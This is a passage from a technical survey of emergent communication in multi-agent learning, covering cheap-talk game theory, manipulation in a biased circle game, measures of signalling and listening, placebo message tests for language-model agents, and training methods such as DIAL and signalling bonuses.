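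A sender observes a state *x*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and sends a message that has no direct effect on either agent's payoff. A receiver then chooses an action *y*. The receiver wants *y* to equal *x*, while the sender wants it to equal *x* + *b*, where *b* is the sender's bias. Each loses the square of the distance between *y* and its ideal action.

With any bias of this kind, the sender cannot report exact states. If the receiver took reports at face value, a sender with a bias of 0.1 who saw 0.5 would report 0.6. A receiver who knew this would discount the report, and the sender would exaggerate more. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which interval the state lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem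 stands.

Suppose the sender has two messages, "low" for states below some cut *c* and "high" for states above it. The receiver answers each message with the middle of its interval, which is *c*/2 for "low" and (1 + *c*)/2 for "high". A sender whose state is exactly *c* must find both answers equally good, because otherwise senders just beside the cut would switch messages. That sender's ideal action is *c* + *b*, so *c* + *b* must lie halfway between the two answers:

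*c* + *b* = *c*/2 + 1/4, which gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.1, the cut is at 0.3, and the receiver answers with 0.15 or 0.65. A sender at 0.3 would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. With a bias of 0.25, the cut is at 0, so the "low" interval vanishes and only babbling remains.

The same reasoning applies to longer lists of messages. Each interval must be longer than the one below it by 4*b*. Three intervals therefore take up at least 12*b* of the available length, so they fit only if the bias is below 1/12. The table gives the most informative equilibrium for several biases.

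| Sender's bias | Largest number of intervals | Cuts | Reduction in the receiver's expected loss, compared with babbling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | – | 100% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0% |

A code that helps the receiver also reduces the sender's expected loss by the same amount, because the sender's expected loss is always the receiver's plus *b*². But babbling is still an equilibrium at every bias, so the theorem shows what agents could sustain, not whether they will reach it.

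The summary by Cao and colleagues is accurate if it means that communication ends once the agents' interests diverge by more than some finite amount. But that would explain why their selfish agents failed only if the conflict in the bargaining game exceeds this threshold, which they do not measure. The game leaves plenty of room for common interest, since two agents who value the items differently can both gain from a well-chosen trade.

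### Learning to talk to someone with other interests

Garrido-Merchán observes that reinforcement learning researchers, unlike game theorists, ask whether agents will learn a useful code through training. Two groups have tested this by putting learners into Crawford and Sobel's game.

Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, simulated a sender and a receiver that learned independently. The pair ended up playing an equilibrium of the game, and the sender's messages became less informative as its bias grew.

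Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, let only the sender learn. The sender keeps a running estimate of the reward for each message in each state, usually sends the messages with the best estimates, and occasionally sends one at random. The receiver always knows the sender's current code and chooses the best action given that code. In simulations with no bias and 21 possible states, a sender that started by babbling always ended with a code that achieved between 98.0 and 99.5 per cent of the benefit of full disclosure.

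Calvano and colleagues proved that when the sender is biased, its code never settles on an equilibrium, except when the bias is too small to matter on a grid of separate states. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender used the same message for all the highest states but kept changing its code below a cutoff. In each of these lower states, it gains by using the message for a slightly higher state. The receiver then interprets that message as a lower state, so the sender needs a new one for the higher states. Eventually the sender uses some message only in random experiments, so the receiver treats it as uninformative and answers with 0.5. That answer suits the sender in states near the middle, so it starts using the message there, and the cycle continues.

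With the shifting code, both the sender and the receiver earned more on average than in the best equilibrium of the original game. This result depends on the receiver knowing the code perfectly even as it changes. Calvano and colleagues expect a slower receiver to get less out of the messages, and think communication might even collapse into babbling. This difference in the receivers may also be why the two studies reached different conclusions about whether play settles down. Both found that a learning sender can pass on useful information despite a conflict of interest.

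### Two targets on a circle

Neural networks that don't know each other's code can also use an ungrounded channel despite conflicting interests. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) trained a sender and a receiver that each had a target on a circle. The sender's target was a random angle, and the receiver's was a fixed number of degrees further round, an offset called the bias. The sender saw its own target and sent one discrete symbol. The receiver saw only the symbol and guessed an angle. Each agent's loss was the angle between the guess and its own target.

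With a bias of 0° the agents want the same thing, and at 180° every degree that one gains is lost by the other. If the receiver learns nothing from the symbols, each agent loses 90° on average, so a combined loss below 180° shows that the receiver got information from them. The agents had no other way to communicate, since the receiver's guess ended the game.

The researchers tested biases from 0° to 180° in steps of 30°. For each bias, they tried 100 training configurations, averaged each over five seeds, and reported the best. The lowest combined loss rose steadily with the bias. Information transfer became chaotic and negligible at 120°, and there was none at 180°. Because they reported only the best configurations, these results show what standard learning methods can achieve, not what they usually do.

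Communication broke down roughly where the sender's incentives would predict. If the receiver always worked out the exact target, the sender's loss would equal the bias. The sender therefore does better when the receiver learns the exact target than when it learns nothing if the bias is below 90°, and worse if the bias is above 90°.

Crawford and Sobel's rule for intervals allows less communication in this game than in theirs. Going round the circle in one direction, each arc of targets that share a symbol would have to be longer than the one before by four times the bias. This is impossible because the first arc also follows the last, so it would have to be longer than the last. So for any bias between 0° and 180°, this game has no equilibrium in which the symbols help the receiver. Noukhovitch and colleagues did not calculate the equilibria, but they report that their agents generally never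 converged to one policy and kept the loss low while their policies shifted. This looks much like the result in the study by Calvano and colleagues, where the learning sender's code kept changing.

### When only the receiver benefits

In another version, the sender's message was a number drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and width the sender had learned. This channel had a lower combined loss than discrete symbols. But in the best runs at biases of 120° and 150°, the receiver found its own target almost exactly, while the sender's loss was about equal to the bias, more than the 90° it would have lost if its messages had been useless.

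Noukhovitch and colleagues call this *manipulation*, and reserve "communication" for cases in which both agents do better than they would without messages. They suggest choosing training configurations by the sum of the agents' squared losses. With a bias of 60°, the combined loss is 60° whether the receiver guesses its own target or the midpoint between the two targets. The sum of squares is 3,600 for the first guess and 1,800 for the second, so this measure favours the midpoint, which splits the loss equally. It is a rule of thumb, and the best runs it selects can still be manipulative.

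The manipulation was partly due to a technical problem. When the sender learned the logarithm of the curve's variance instead of the variance, the losses were roughly even, including at 120°. The original sender apparently could not learn to blur its messages enough to protect itself.

### Why one bargainer kept quiet

Noukhovitch and colleagues also rebuilt the bargaining experiment, with help from the original researchers. Their selfish agents behaved much as before with proposals, but the researchers could not reproduce the result for symbols. In the original, agent B took nearly everything without the symbol channel, while the two agents earned similar amounts on average with it. In the new version, agent A dominated whether or not the symbol channel was open. The original split may be less fair than it looks, because two agents that take turns winning everything also earn similar amounts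 on average.

To check whether the symbols were too hard to learn, the researchers replaced them with three switches, one for each type of item, that let an agent show or hide each number in its real proposal. These messages had a meaning from the start, so an agent only had to learn whether to turn the switches on. It could withhold a number but not misreport it. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, describes a branch of economic theory about senders in this position.

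Agent B showed much of its proposal, but agent A hid everything, and the rewards stayed the same as with no channel. Agent A was already taking nearly all the items without communicating, and it earned less whenever both agents could see the proposals, so it had an incentive to keep them hidden. At least in this version of the game, the symbols' lack of meaning did not stop the agents from communicating.

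Agent A's advantage came from how the game ended. Agent B had learned to accept whatever it was offered, since refusing risked ending with nothing. The researchers changed the rule so that a game ended only when an agent repeated the proposal its opponent had just made. The two selfish agents then did equally badly without a channel, and both earned clearly more when exchanging symbols, although training remained somewhat unstable and the total reward was low.

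The agents in this version were as selfish as before, so they do not need a shared reward to use a symbol channel. But the rule did bring their interests closer together. To finish a game, they now had to match proposals they could not see, and agent A could no longer win by staying silent.

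## How can one tell whether agents are using their messages?

In the bargaining experiments, the main sign that agents used the symbol channel was a higher joint score. Scores are a coarse guide, because agents can play better or worse for reasons unrelated to their messages. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, divide the question in two. An agent shows *positive signalling* if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows *positive listening* if some message changes how it behaves. They write the second condition as

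‖π(*o*, *m*) − π(*o*, 0)‖ > 0

Here π(*o*, *m*) is the listener's policy after observation *o* and message *m*, and 0 is a blank message of all zeros. The bars denote the distance between the trajectories in the two cases.

Positive signalling and positive listening can each occur without the other. In Lewis's game, a sender that gives informative signals is signalling positively even if the receiver ignores them. A receiver that does act 1 after A and act 2 after B is listening positively even if the sender chooses its signals by tossing a coin. A tiny shift in probabilities is enough to count as either behaviour, so almost any pair of neural networks shows both to some degree. Researchers therefore try to measure how strong each behaviour is.

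### Mutual information

Most of their measures rely on *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose an agent sends A or B and then does act 1 or act 2, and that over many games the four combinations occur with these frequencies:

| | Act 1 | Act 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Message A | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Message B | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each message and each act occurs half the time. If they were unrelated, every combination would have a frequency of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Mutual information compares the actual frequencies with these:

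I(*m*; *a*) = Σ p(*a*, *m*) ln [p(*a*, *m*) / (p(*a*) p(*m*))]

The two common combinations contribute 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.25), or 0.188 each. The two rare ones contribute 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.25), or −0.092 each. The total is about 0.19. It would be 0 if messages and acts were unrelated, and ln 2, or 0.693, if the message always matched the act. These figures are in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms, and one bit is 0.693 nats. Averaging Skyrms's informational content over all signals and states gives the mutual information between them.

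The mutual information between two quantities cannot exceed the entropy, or variability, of either one. *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) uses this limit to put messages of different sizes on one scale. The scaled score can be high even when the messages carry little information. If an agent sends A and takes action 1 in 99 games out of 100, and sends B and takes action 2 in the other, its scaled score is 1, the maximum, but the mutual information is only 0.056 nats.

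### Six measures and their blind spots

In the table, *m* is the sender's message, *a* is the sender's own act and *b* is the listener's act.

| Measure | Formula | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gain | Reward after training with a channel, minus reward after training without one | Does not show how the channel helped |
| Speaker consistency | I(*m*; *a*) over all games | Ignores the listener |
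| Context independence | Average over concepts *c* of p(*m*′ given *c*) × p(*c* given *m*′), where *m*′ is the message that makes *c* most probable | Penalizes synonyms |
| Message entropy | −Σ p(*m*) ln p(*m*) | Cannot tell a consistent sender from one that always sends the same thing |
| Instantaneous coordination | I(*m*; *b*) over all games | Misses reactions that depend on the situation |
| Causal influence of communication | I(*m*; *b*) within each game, as the researcher varies *m*, averaged over games | Covers only the next act |

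Lowe and colleagues treat a gain in reward from adding a channel as sufficient evidence that agents use it. Lazaridou and Baroni are more cautious, because the extra network capacity that comes with a channel may help agents learn even if they never communicate. A comparison group with the same network and random messages would control for this. The lack of a gain is weak evidence that agents ignore the channel, since agents without one may do just as well by settling on a convention about how to act.

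*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) introduced speaker consistency and instantaneous coordination, though its version of speaker consistency is scaled from 0 to 1. Speaker consistency does not account for the listener, and it does not detect messages about anything other than the sender's next action, such as an earlier observation.

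Context independence measures whether each concept has its own symbol, so researchers must list the concepts in advance. Suppose a sender uses two symbols for red objects, each half the time, and uses neither for anything else. Red then scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, although a listener who knows both symbols never makes a mistake.

The entropy of an agent's messages is useful only in a comparison. An agent that always sends A has an entropy of 0, but an agent that consistently matches its messages to its inputs also has an entropy of 0 for any single input. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey, lists scores that compare the entropy of all messages with the entropy that remains once the input is known. The difference is the mutual information between messages and inputs.

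Lowe and colleagues show how instantaneous coordination can miss listening. Suppose a sender truthfully announces its next act and a listener chooses the best reply. If the payoffs change at random every game, the best reply to act 1 is act 1 about as often as act 2. Averaged over games, the announcement and the reply look unrelated, even though the listener uses the announcement. The measure can also be high when the listener ignores the message. This happens if both agents can see a light and, whenever it is red, the sender sends A and the listener turns left.

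### Changing the message and nothing else

The causal influence of communication avoids both errors by intervening in the game. Within one game, the researcher holds the listener's observation and network fixed, feeds the listener each possible message in turn, and records the probability of each act. The mutual information between message and act within that game measures how much the message affected the listener's act. The researcher then averages the result over many games.

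If the listener does act 1 with probability 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B, and the two messages have equal weight, the joint frequencies are those in the table above and the influence is 0.19. If the probability is 0.8 after both messages, the influence is 0. A shared observation can no longer create a false connection between message and action, because the researcher chooses the message regardless of what either agent sees.

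The measured influence of messages depends on how the researcher weights them. The published algorithm weights each message by the probability that the sender would send it in that game. In a perfect Lewis code, the sender always sends A in state 1 and B in state 2, so the message sent gets all the weight, and the listener's average behaviour is the same as its behaviour after that message. The measured influence is therefore 0 in both states, although the listener depends entirely on the message. Weighting all messages equally gives 0.693 instead.

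Occasional listening can also be missed if one looks only at the average. Jaques and colleagues computed a similar quantity, and also used it as a training reward, for agents that harvest apples in a small simulated world. An agent's influence was above its own average in fewer than 10 per cent of time steps. For agents trained to be influential, instantaneous coordination was high at those moments but not over the whole game.

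### Signals that nobody needed

Lowe and colleagues tested the measures on two agents with partly overlapping interests. The agents played matrix games, in which each agent has a table giving its payoff for every combination of acts. Each agent saw both tables. They took turns to send one symbol each, then acted at the same time. They chose from four symbols in games with two acts per agent, six in games with four acts and ten in games with eight.

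When the payoffs were the same in every round, the agents never learned to communicate. The researchers then drew new random payoffs for each round to make each agent less certain what the other would do. Speaker consistency in the two-act games rose to about 0.2. An agent with two equally common messages would get this score if its message matched its act about 80 per cent of the time. In a plot of one pair's choices, an agent also appeared to announce its next act.

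To check whether the agents were communicating, the researchers retrained them under three other conditions. In the first, a random symbol replaced every message before it reached the partner. In the second, each agent used separate networks for actions and messages. In the third, the researchers left the output layer that produces messages untrained.

| Training condition | Speaker consistency, 2×2 games | 4×4 games | 8×8 games | Reward, 2×2 games |
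|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 | 1.43 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 | 1.42 |
| Separate networks | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 | 1.41 |
| Untrained message layer | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 | 1.39 |

Scrambling the messages made almost no difference to speaker consistency, so the agents' messages matched their actions even when no partner could have responded to them. Rewards were also nearly equal with and without scrambling.

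The false signal arises because a standard network computes acts and messages from the same layers. These shared layers process the payoffs and pass the result to two small output layers, one for the act and one for the message. Each output layer can only draw straight boundaries through the representation it receives, so for the agent to choose well, the shared layers must place inputs that call for act 1 in one region and inputs that call for act 2 in another. The message layer divides the same space, and even with random weights, its boundaries tend to fall between the two regions. The agent then sends different symbols before different acts.

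The other two conditions support this explanation. An untrained message layer produced most of the effect in the small games and a stronger effect than normal in the largest. Using separate networks removed nearly all of the effect, though 0.124 remained in the 4×4 games. The pattern also appeared when the agents remembered the previous five rounds, with scores of 0.169 normally, 0.195 with scrambled messages and 0.016 with separate networks.

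The messages were also of little use to a listener. Probe classifiers trained to predict the partner's action did about as well without the partner's message as with it. Both agents could already see the payoffs, so each could work out what the other was likely to do.

### A floor that is not zero

Lowe and colleagues also calculated causal influence for the normally trained agents. The minimum in their results is the value causal influence takes when changing the message has no effect on the listener.

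| Game | Symbols | Reported minimum | Reported average | Games within 2 per cent of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 4 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 89.3% |
| 4×4 | 6 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 97.9% |
| 8×8 | 10 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 99.9% |

An average of 1.408 is only 0.022 above the minimum, though it looks large next to a speaker consistency of 0.2. The minimum is the natural logarithm of the number of symbols, and ln 4 is 1.386. The algorithm printed in the paper would give a minimum of 0. The higher minimum would arise if, for example, the calculation weighted all symbols equally and divided by that weight once too often inside the logarithm. The minimum needs to be subtracted before these figures are compared with another study's.

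The 2 per cent margin is also fairly generous, at 0.028 in the 2×2 games. If the part above the floor is ordinary mutual information, messages could shift the probability of an act between 38 and 62 per cent without exceeding the margin. The figures therefore support the claim that messages had little effect in most games, but not that the agents never listened. In about a tenth of the small games, the effect was larger than the margin.

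### Why silence can mislead

A simpler test is to cut off the channel after training and see whether the reward drops. Lowe and colleagues warn against this, because neural networks can fail on inputs unlike those they trained on. In their games, the listener receives each message as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the symbol. A blank message is all zeros, which the listener never sees in training, so it may play badly after a blank even if the symbols never gave it any information. They recommend training one set of agents with a channel and another without, both from the start.

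Their definition of positive listening has the same weakness, since it compares each message with a blank one. Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, make silence one of the available symbols so that agents can get used to receiving it. They also define listening with *sensitivity* *s*, which requires that at least *s* other messages would have produced a different response from the message the agent received. A listener that reacts only to silence has a sensitivity of 1, however many symbols there are. For signalling, they test whether a message depends on a particular observation, given everything else the sender has seen and done.

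One can also replace a message with a different one that the listener might receive. Wolff, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments*, did this with two agents that could not see each other and had to keep two balls in play in a version of Pong. At each step, the researchers gave the listener every alternative message and recorded the largest change in its action probabilities. This avoids the weighting problem, because a message counts even if the sender would never have sent it at that moment.

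The shifts were large at some moments and close to nothing at others. To find out whether this mattered for play, the researchers replaced messages with noise at selected moments and measured how many steps a game lasted. They repeated the test in a second game, in which two agents collected targets before a countdown expired. These are the results for messages of one symbol:

| Game | No noise | Noise only when the listener was insensitive | Noise only when it was sensitive | Noise throughout |
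|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 844 | 803 | 444 | 460 |
| Collecting targets | 231 | 256 | 47 | 47 |

Noise hurt performance mostly at the sensitive moments, which is good evidence that the agents relied on messages then and largely ignored them otherwise. In the collecting game, however, noise left the agents worse off than agents trained without a channel. Agents that have learned to rely on messages do worse when the messages are corrupted, so the size of the drop overstates how much the channel contributes. The test was also less clear with longer messages. With four symbols in the collecting game, the averages ranged only from 99 steps without noise to 76 with noise throughout.

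### Placebo messages for language models

Agents built from language models need an even stricter comparison, because almost any change to a model's input can change its answer. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) shifted the answer options of multiple-choice questions by one place, or gave the model a message written for another question. These changes carried no information about the right answer, but they created about as much apparent room for improvement as real messages did. In six of seven groups of questions, the real message still produced between 1 and 30 more correct answers than another question's message. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) compares the original message with no message and with a neutral placebo message in the same format.

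Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, adapt the older measures to models that pass each other their internal numerical states instead of text. For positive signalling, they test whether the message reveals if the sender's answer is correct. For positive listening, they compare the receiver's predictions with and without the message. For causal influence, they compare the real message with one the same sender produced for another question.

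Two comparisons measure how useful a message is. The first compares the receiver's accuracy when it gets the real message with its accuracy when it gets a message from a different question, which isolates the value of the content. The second compares the real message with one the receiver generates itself using the same amount of computation. If the receiver does equally well with its own message, the sender contributed nothing that the receiver lacked.

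The total effect of a message is the effect of the other question's message plus the effect of the content. The table shows these effects, in percentage points of accuracy, for two sizes of Qwen3 on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH-500).

| Model and test | Total effect | Effect of another question's message | Effect of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GSM8K | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
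| 8B, GSM8K | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| 4B, MATH-500 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| 8B, MATH-500 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

On GSM8K, useful message content helped the smaller model, but receiving any message at all hurt it about as much, so it showed no net gain. On MATH-500, more than half of the gain came from messages about the wrong problem. The samples were small (40 to 100 questions), and the larger model's gain from content on MATH-500 was too small to distinguish from zero.

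Responding to a message's content is also different from benefiting from it. Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, gave each of two agents one of the two facts needed to answer a science question. The receiving agent was right 72.6 per cent of the time with no message, 80.8 per cent with the right message and 46.8 per cent with a message meant for another question. The 34-point gap between right and wrong messages shows that the agent used the content, but communication improved its accuracy by only 8.2 points. An agent may even rely too much on messages. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), an incorrect message changed up to 32 per cent of the answers that a model would otherwise have got right.

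### An order for the tests

Lowe and colleagues advise using several measures together, always including reward and causal influence. The later studies suggest doing so in roughly this order:

1. Train agents from the start with a working channel, with a channel that delivers random symbols, and with no channel. Use several seeds for each. If the working channel beats the random one, the agents are getting something from their messages. If it does not, they may still be listening without benefit, so continue.
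2. Test listening by changing one message at a time and holding everything else fixed. Use messages that the listener could really receive, and compare the shift with a placebo or with repeated identical runs. Look at individual moments as well as the average. There is one shortcut: if all the network's weights on incoming messages are zero, it cannot be listening. Weights above zero prove nothing, and in the matrix games they were about as large as the weights on the payoffs.
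3. Measure signalling with mutual information, using observations as well as acts. Shuffle the messages to find the score that chance alone produces, which in the matrix games was between 0.001 and 0.016. Then repeat the measurement with a separate message network to rule out the effect of shared layers.
4. Deliver wrong messages at the moments when the listener is most sensitive, and see whether the reward falls. This shows whether its reactions matter to the task.
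5. Look for other routes. Lazaridou and Baroni point to agents that passed information through the number of turns they took before ending a game, whatever symbols they sent. Scrambling the symbols would leave that signal intact, so the researcher also has to fix the number of turns.

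## Why do agents that share a goal often fail to find a code?

Barrett's urn learners shared a reward and nearly always found at least a partial code, but neural networks that share a reward often never begin to use their channel. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) reports that agents which do begin usually find a code that works reasonably well. Starting is hard because neither agent gains anything by starting alone.

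### Two leans multiplied together

Take Lewis's game with two equally likely states again. A neutral sender sends A or B with equal probability, whatever the state. Suppose the sender instead leans towards a code by a small amount *e*, so that it sends A in state 1 and B in state 2 with probability 1/2 + *e*. Suppose the listener leans towards the same code by *d*, doing act 1 after A and act 2 after B with probability 1/2 + *d*. They succeed if both follow the code or if both depart from it:

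(1/2 + *e*)(1/2 + *d*) + (1/2 − *e*)(1/2 − *d*) = 1/2 + 2*ed*

If the listener is neutral (*d* = 0), success stays at 1/2 however far the sender leans, and the same is true with the roles reversed. Each agent's incentive to lean further is twice its partner's lean, so two neutral agents have no incentive to lean at all. Two agents that each lean by 0.05 succeed 50.5 per cent of the time if they lean towards the same code and 49.5 per cent if they lean towards opposite codes, in which case each learns to undo its lean.

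Agents that share a goal often fail to find a code because they face what researchers call a *joint exploration problem*. A learner normally explores by trying random actions and repeating those that earn a reward, but here a random choice earns a reward only if the partner happens to make the matching one. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) add in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that when a listener misreads a useful message, the sender gets no reward and becomes less likely to send it again.

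In this smallest game the agents can leave the neutral state, because two leans in the same direction reinforce each other, which is how the urn learners reached a perfect code. But the leans grow slowly while they are small, and common training methods slow them further. Many add an entropy bonus, which rewards random behaviour so that agents do not settle on a choice too soon. For a small lean, the entropy of the sender's choice is about ln 2 − 2*e*², so a bonus with weight β changes the sender's incentive from 2*d* to 2*d* − 4β*e*. If the listener ignores the signals, *d* is 0, and even a tiny bonus pushes the sender back to neutral.

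### A good answer that needs no message

The trap is harder to escape if the listener has a safe action, one that does well without any message. Let state 1 occur with probability *p*, where *p* is more than 1/2. A listener that always does act 1 succeeds with probability *p*. A listener that follows the code succeeds with probability 1/2 + *e*, whichever state is more common. Listening helps only if 1/2 + *e* exceeds *p*. The same threshold applies to a listener that keeps to act 1 after A and reacts only to B.

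If the states are equally likely, a listener gains by paying attention as soon as the sender's signals depend even slightly on the state. If state 1 occurs 90 per cent of the time, the sender must already be sending the right signal more than 90 per cent of the time before the listener gains anything. The sender has no reason to become that reliable while the listener is ignoring its signals.

Evolving populations get stuck in the same way, as in the earlier example of receivers who ignore signals. In *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games*, Hofbauer and Huttegger (2008) weight each state by its importance as well as its probability, so, as Skyrms notes, a rare state such as a predator being nearby can still be worth signalling. Skyrms also reports that if receivers experiment twice as often as senders, the outcome in which signals carry no information is unstable whatever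 the probabilities of the states.

Agents may fail to find a code when they can already score well without one. Villanger and Bojesen (2023) tested neural networks on two games in *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting*. In a bargaining game, two agents with a shared reward can score about 0.92 of the maximum without any messages. In a guessing game similar to Mastermind, one agent knows a sequence of three letters that the other must guess, and without messages the pair can expect at most 0.11. When the agents could send messages made of continuous numbers and were trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, the best scores averaged 0.95 in the bargaining game and 0.78 in the guessing game. They thus achieved about two fifths of the possible improvement from messages in the first game and three quarters in the second. Villanger and Bojesen suspect that the bargainers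 found it easier to learn a policy without communication.

### Sending the listener's errors back to the sender

One remedy is to give the sender more to learn from than the final reward. Foerster and colleagues compared two methods for agents that share a reward and can exchange only a few bits after training.

In *reinforced inter-agent learning* (RIAL), each agent treats a message as one more action. Its network estimates the future reward for each message, and the agent usually sends the one with the highest estimate. The researchers had to stop the agents from learning from old games, because a game recorded when the partner behaved differently is misleading.

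In *differentiable inter-agent learning* (DIAL), the sender's network passes a real number directly to the listener's network during training. The listener's network calculates how a slightly different number would have changed its error, and training uses the result to adjust the sender's network. After training, a positive number becomes a 1 and any other number a 0. Random noise on the channel during training separates the numbers, which would otherwise cluster in the middle of the range, into two groups that remain distinct after this rounding.

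A small example shows why this helps. The sender sees a bit *s*₁, the listener sees a bit *s*₂, and the pair's reward is (−1) raised to the power *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *a*, where *a* is the listener's action. Before the agents have a code, every message is followed by +1 and −1 equally often. A RIAL sender predicts a reward of 0, which matches the average, so its expected correction is zero. In DIAL, the correction also depends on what the listener saw and did in that game, so the corrections for wins and losses do not cancel. DIAL does need the listener's network to react to the message in some way, but the network's random initial weights normally ensure that.

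Foerster and colleagues tested both methods on an old riddle. Each day a warden puts a randomly chosen prisoner in a room with a light switch, the prisoners' only means of communication. That prisoner may announce that everyone has now been in the room. They all go free if this is true and die if it is false. With four prisoners and a limit of ten days, a single prisoner has 4^88,572 possible policies.

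With three prisoners, both methods found the best policy within 5,000 games. With four, DIAL did best when the prisoners used copies of one network, while RIAL with separate networks did no better than prisoners without a switch. DIAL with separate networks performed about as well as RIAL, so much of its advantage came from the shared network. In another game, two agents had to identify each other's handwritten digit by exchanging one bit at a time. RIAL failed to learn this game, and DIAL learned a binary code for the digits.

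This kind of training turns the agents into one larger network. It suits a designer who trains a whole team of robots in one simulator, but it doesn't work when the agents' owners won't give each other access to their networks.

### Bonuses for signalling and listening

Eccles and colleagues kept their agents separate and gave one or both of them a reason to start using the channel before the partner did. They added training bonuses for positive signalling and positive listening, which had been used as measurements.

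The signalling bonus rewards a sender for using all its messages about equally often overall, but predictably in any given situation. Rewarding complete predictability worked badly. To change its usual message in some situation from A to B, a sender has to pass through a stage where both are equally likely, and a strict demand for predictability prevents this. The bonus therefore targets a moderate amount of randomness in each situation, about half the maximum.

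The listening bonus uses a second estimate, which predicts how the listener would act without seeing the messages. The listener earns more the further its actual action probabilities are from that estimate. Neither bonus favours a useful code, because a sender can earn its bonus by reporting something irrelevant, and most ways of reacting to messages make a listener play worse.

In the first test, the sender saw a handwritten digit and sent one of 20 symbols to the listener, which saw a second digit and had to name the sum. A listener that ignores the symbols is right a tenth of the time. In the second test, *Treasure Hunt*, one agent can see which of four tunnels holds a treasure but cannot reach it. The other can reach it but sees only the squares around itself. The researchers trained 50 pairs for each condition. They counted a pair as successful if it scored above 0.2 in the digit game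 or above 13 in Treasure Hunt, where 13 was the best score among 50 pairs without a channel.

| Bonus | Successful pairs, digit sums | Successful pairs, Treasure Hunt | Average reward, Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

The digit game also let the researchers calculate, throughout training, how much each agent could gain by using the channel, given its partner's current behaviour. With no bonus, both agents' possible gains stayed low. The sender's rose first with the listening bonus, and the listener's rose first with the signalling bonus, with the other agent's following in each case. This matches the formula, in which one agent's tendency to use the channel gives the other an incentive to use it.

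The Treasure Hunt agents did use their code. When the researchers replaced all messages with the symbol for one tunnel, the collecting agent in a typical pair reached that tunnel in 36 steps on average, compared with 101 normally. But many pairs learned only a partial code, in which the finder reported on a single tunnel and left its partner to search the other three.

A signalling bonus also cannot replace the task reward. In Villanger and Bojesen's guessing game with discrete symbols, agents that learned to send messages from the bonus alone scored 0.55, those that learned from the task reward alone scored 0.69, and those that learned from both scored 0.78. Eccles and colleagues tested only agents with a shared reward, and warn that an agent trained to signal or to listen could be easier to exploit if the agents' interests conflict.

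### Paying the sender for influence

Jaques and colleagues used causal influence as a reward for the sender instead of only as a measurement. The reward grows with the difference between the listener's behaviour after a message and the listener's average behaviour across the messages the sender might have sent instead. Calculating it requires access to the listener's policy. In a later version, each agent learned to predict the others' next moves and calculated its influence from those predictions.

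The agents each earned their own reward in two games about harvesting a limited supply of apples. Agents that were also rewarded for influencing others through messages earned more as a group for most of training than agents with the same channel and no such reward. In Cleanup, where some agents must keep a river clean, the best setting trained the messages on influence alone. The researchers argue that influence through a channel must help the listener, since a listener trained only on its own reward can ignore unhelpful messages. Across 100 training conditions, agents that were influenced more by messages earned more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. These agents met repeatedly, so a sender that misled its listeners would lose its influence. That may not hold in a single encounter.

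A reward for influence can also turn ordinary behaviour into a signal. In a version without a communication channel, where agents earned this reward for their moves, one agent learned to move only when it was after an apple. Another agent that saw it moving could then infer that there was an apple outside its own view.

When Eccles and colleagues gave their senders an influence reward, however, none of the 50 pairs in the digit game learned to communicate, and Treasure Hunt showed no significant gain. They explain that for any fixed listener, the most influential way to send messages doesn't depend on what the sender sees. Like the measure, the reward also fails to detect perfect codes, so a sender that always sends the same symbol in a given situation earns nothing. The two groups used different games and different standards of evidence. Jaques and colleagues report the best settings they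 found with five seeds each, while Eccles and colleagues counted successes across 50.

### Finding the channel

All these methods assume that agents have a working channel from the start. But a satellite with a laser link can communicate only with satellites in its line of sight, so it first has to be in the right place. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lo, Schroeder de Witt et al., 2023) studies this problem in a maze. A sender in one room knows which of two exits is correct, and a receiver in another room has to choose. Messages get through only while both agents stand in working phone booths. The reward is 1 for the right exit and −0.5 for the wrong one, so guessing earns 0.25 on average.

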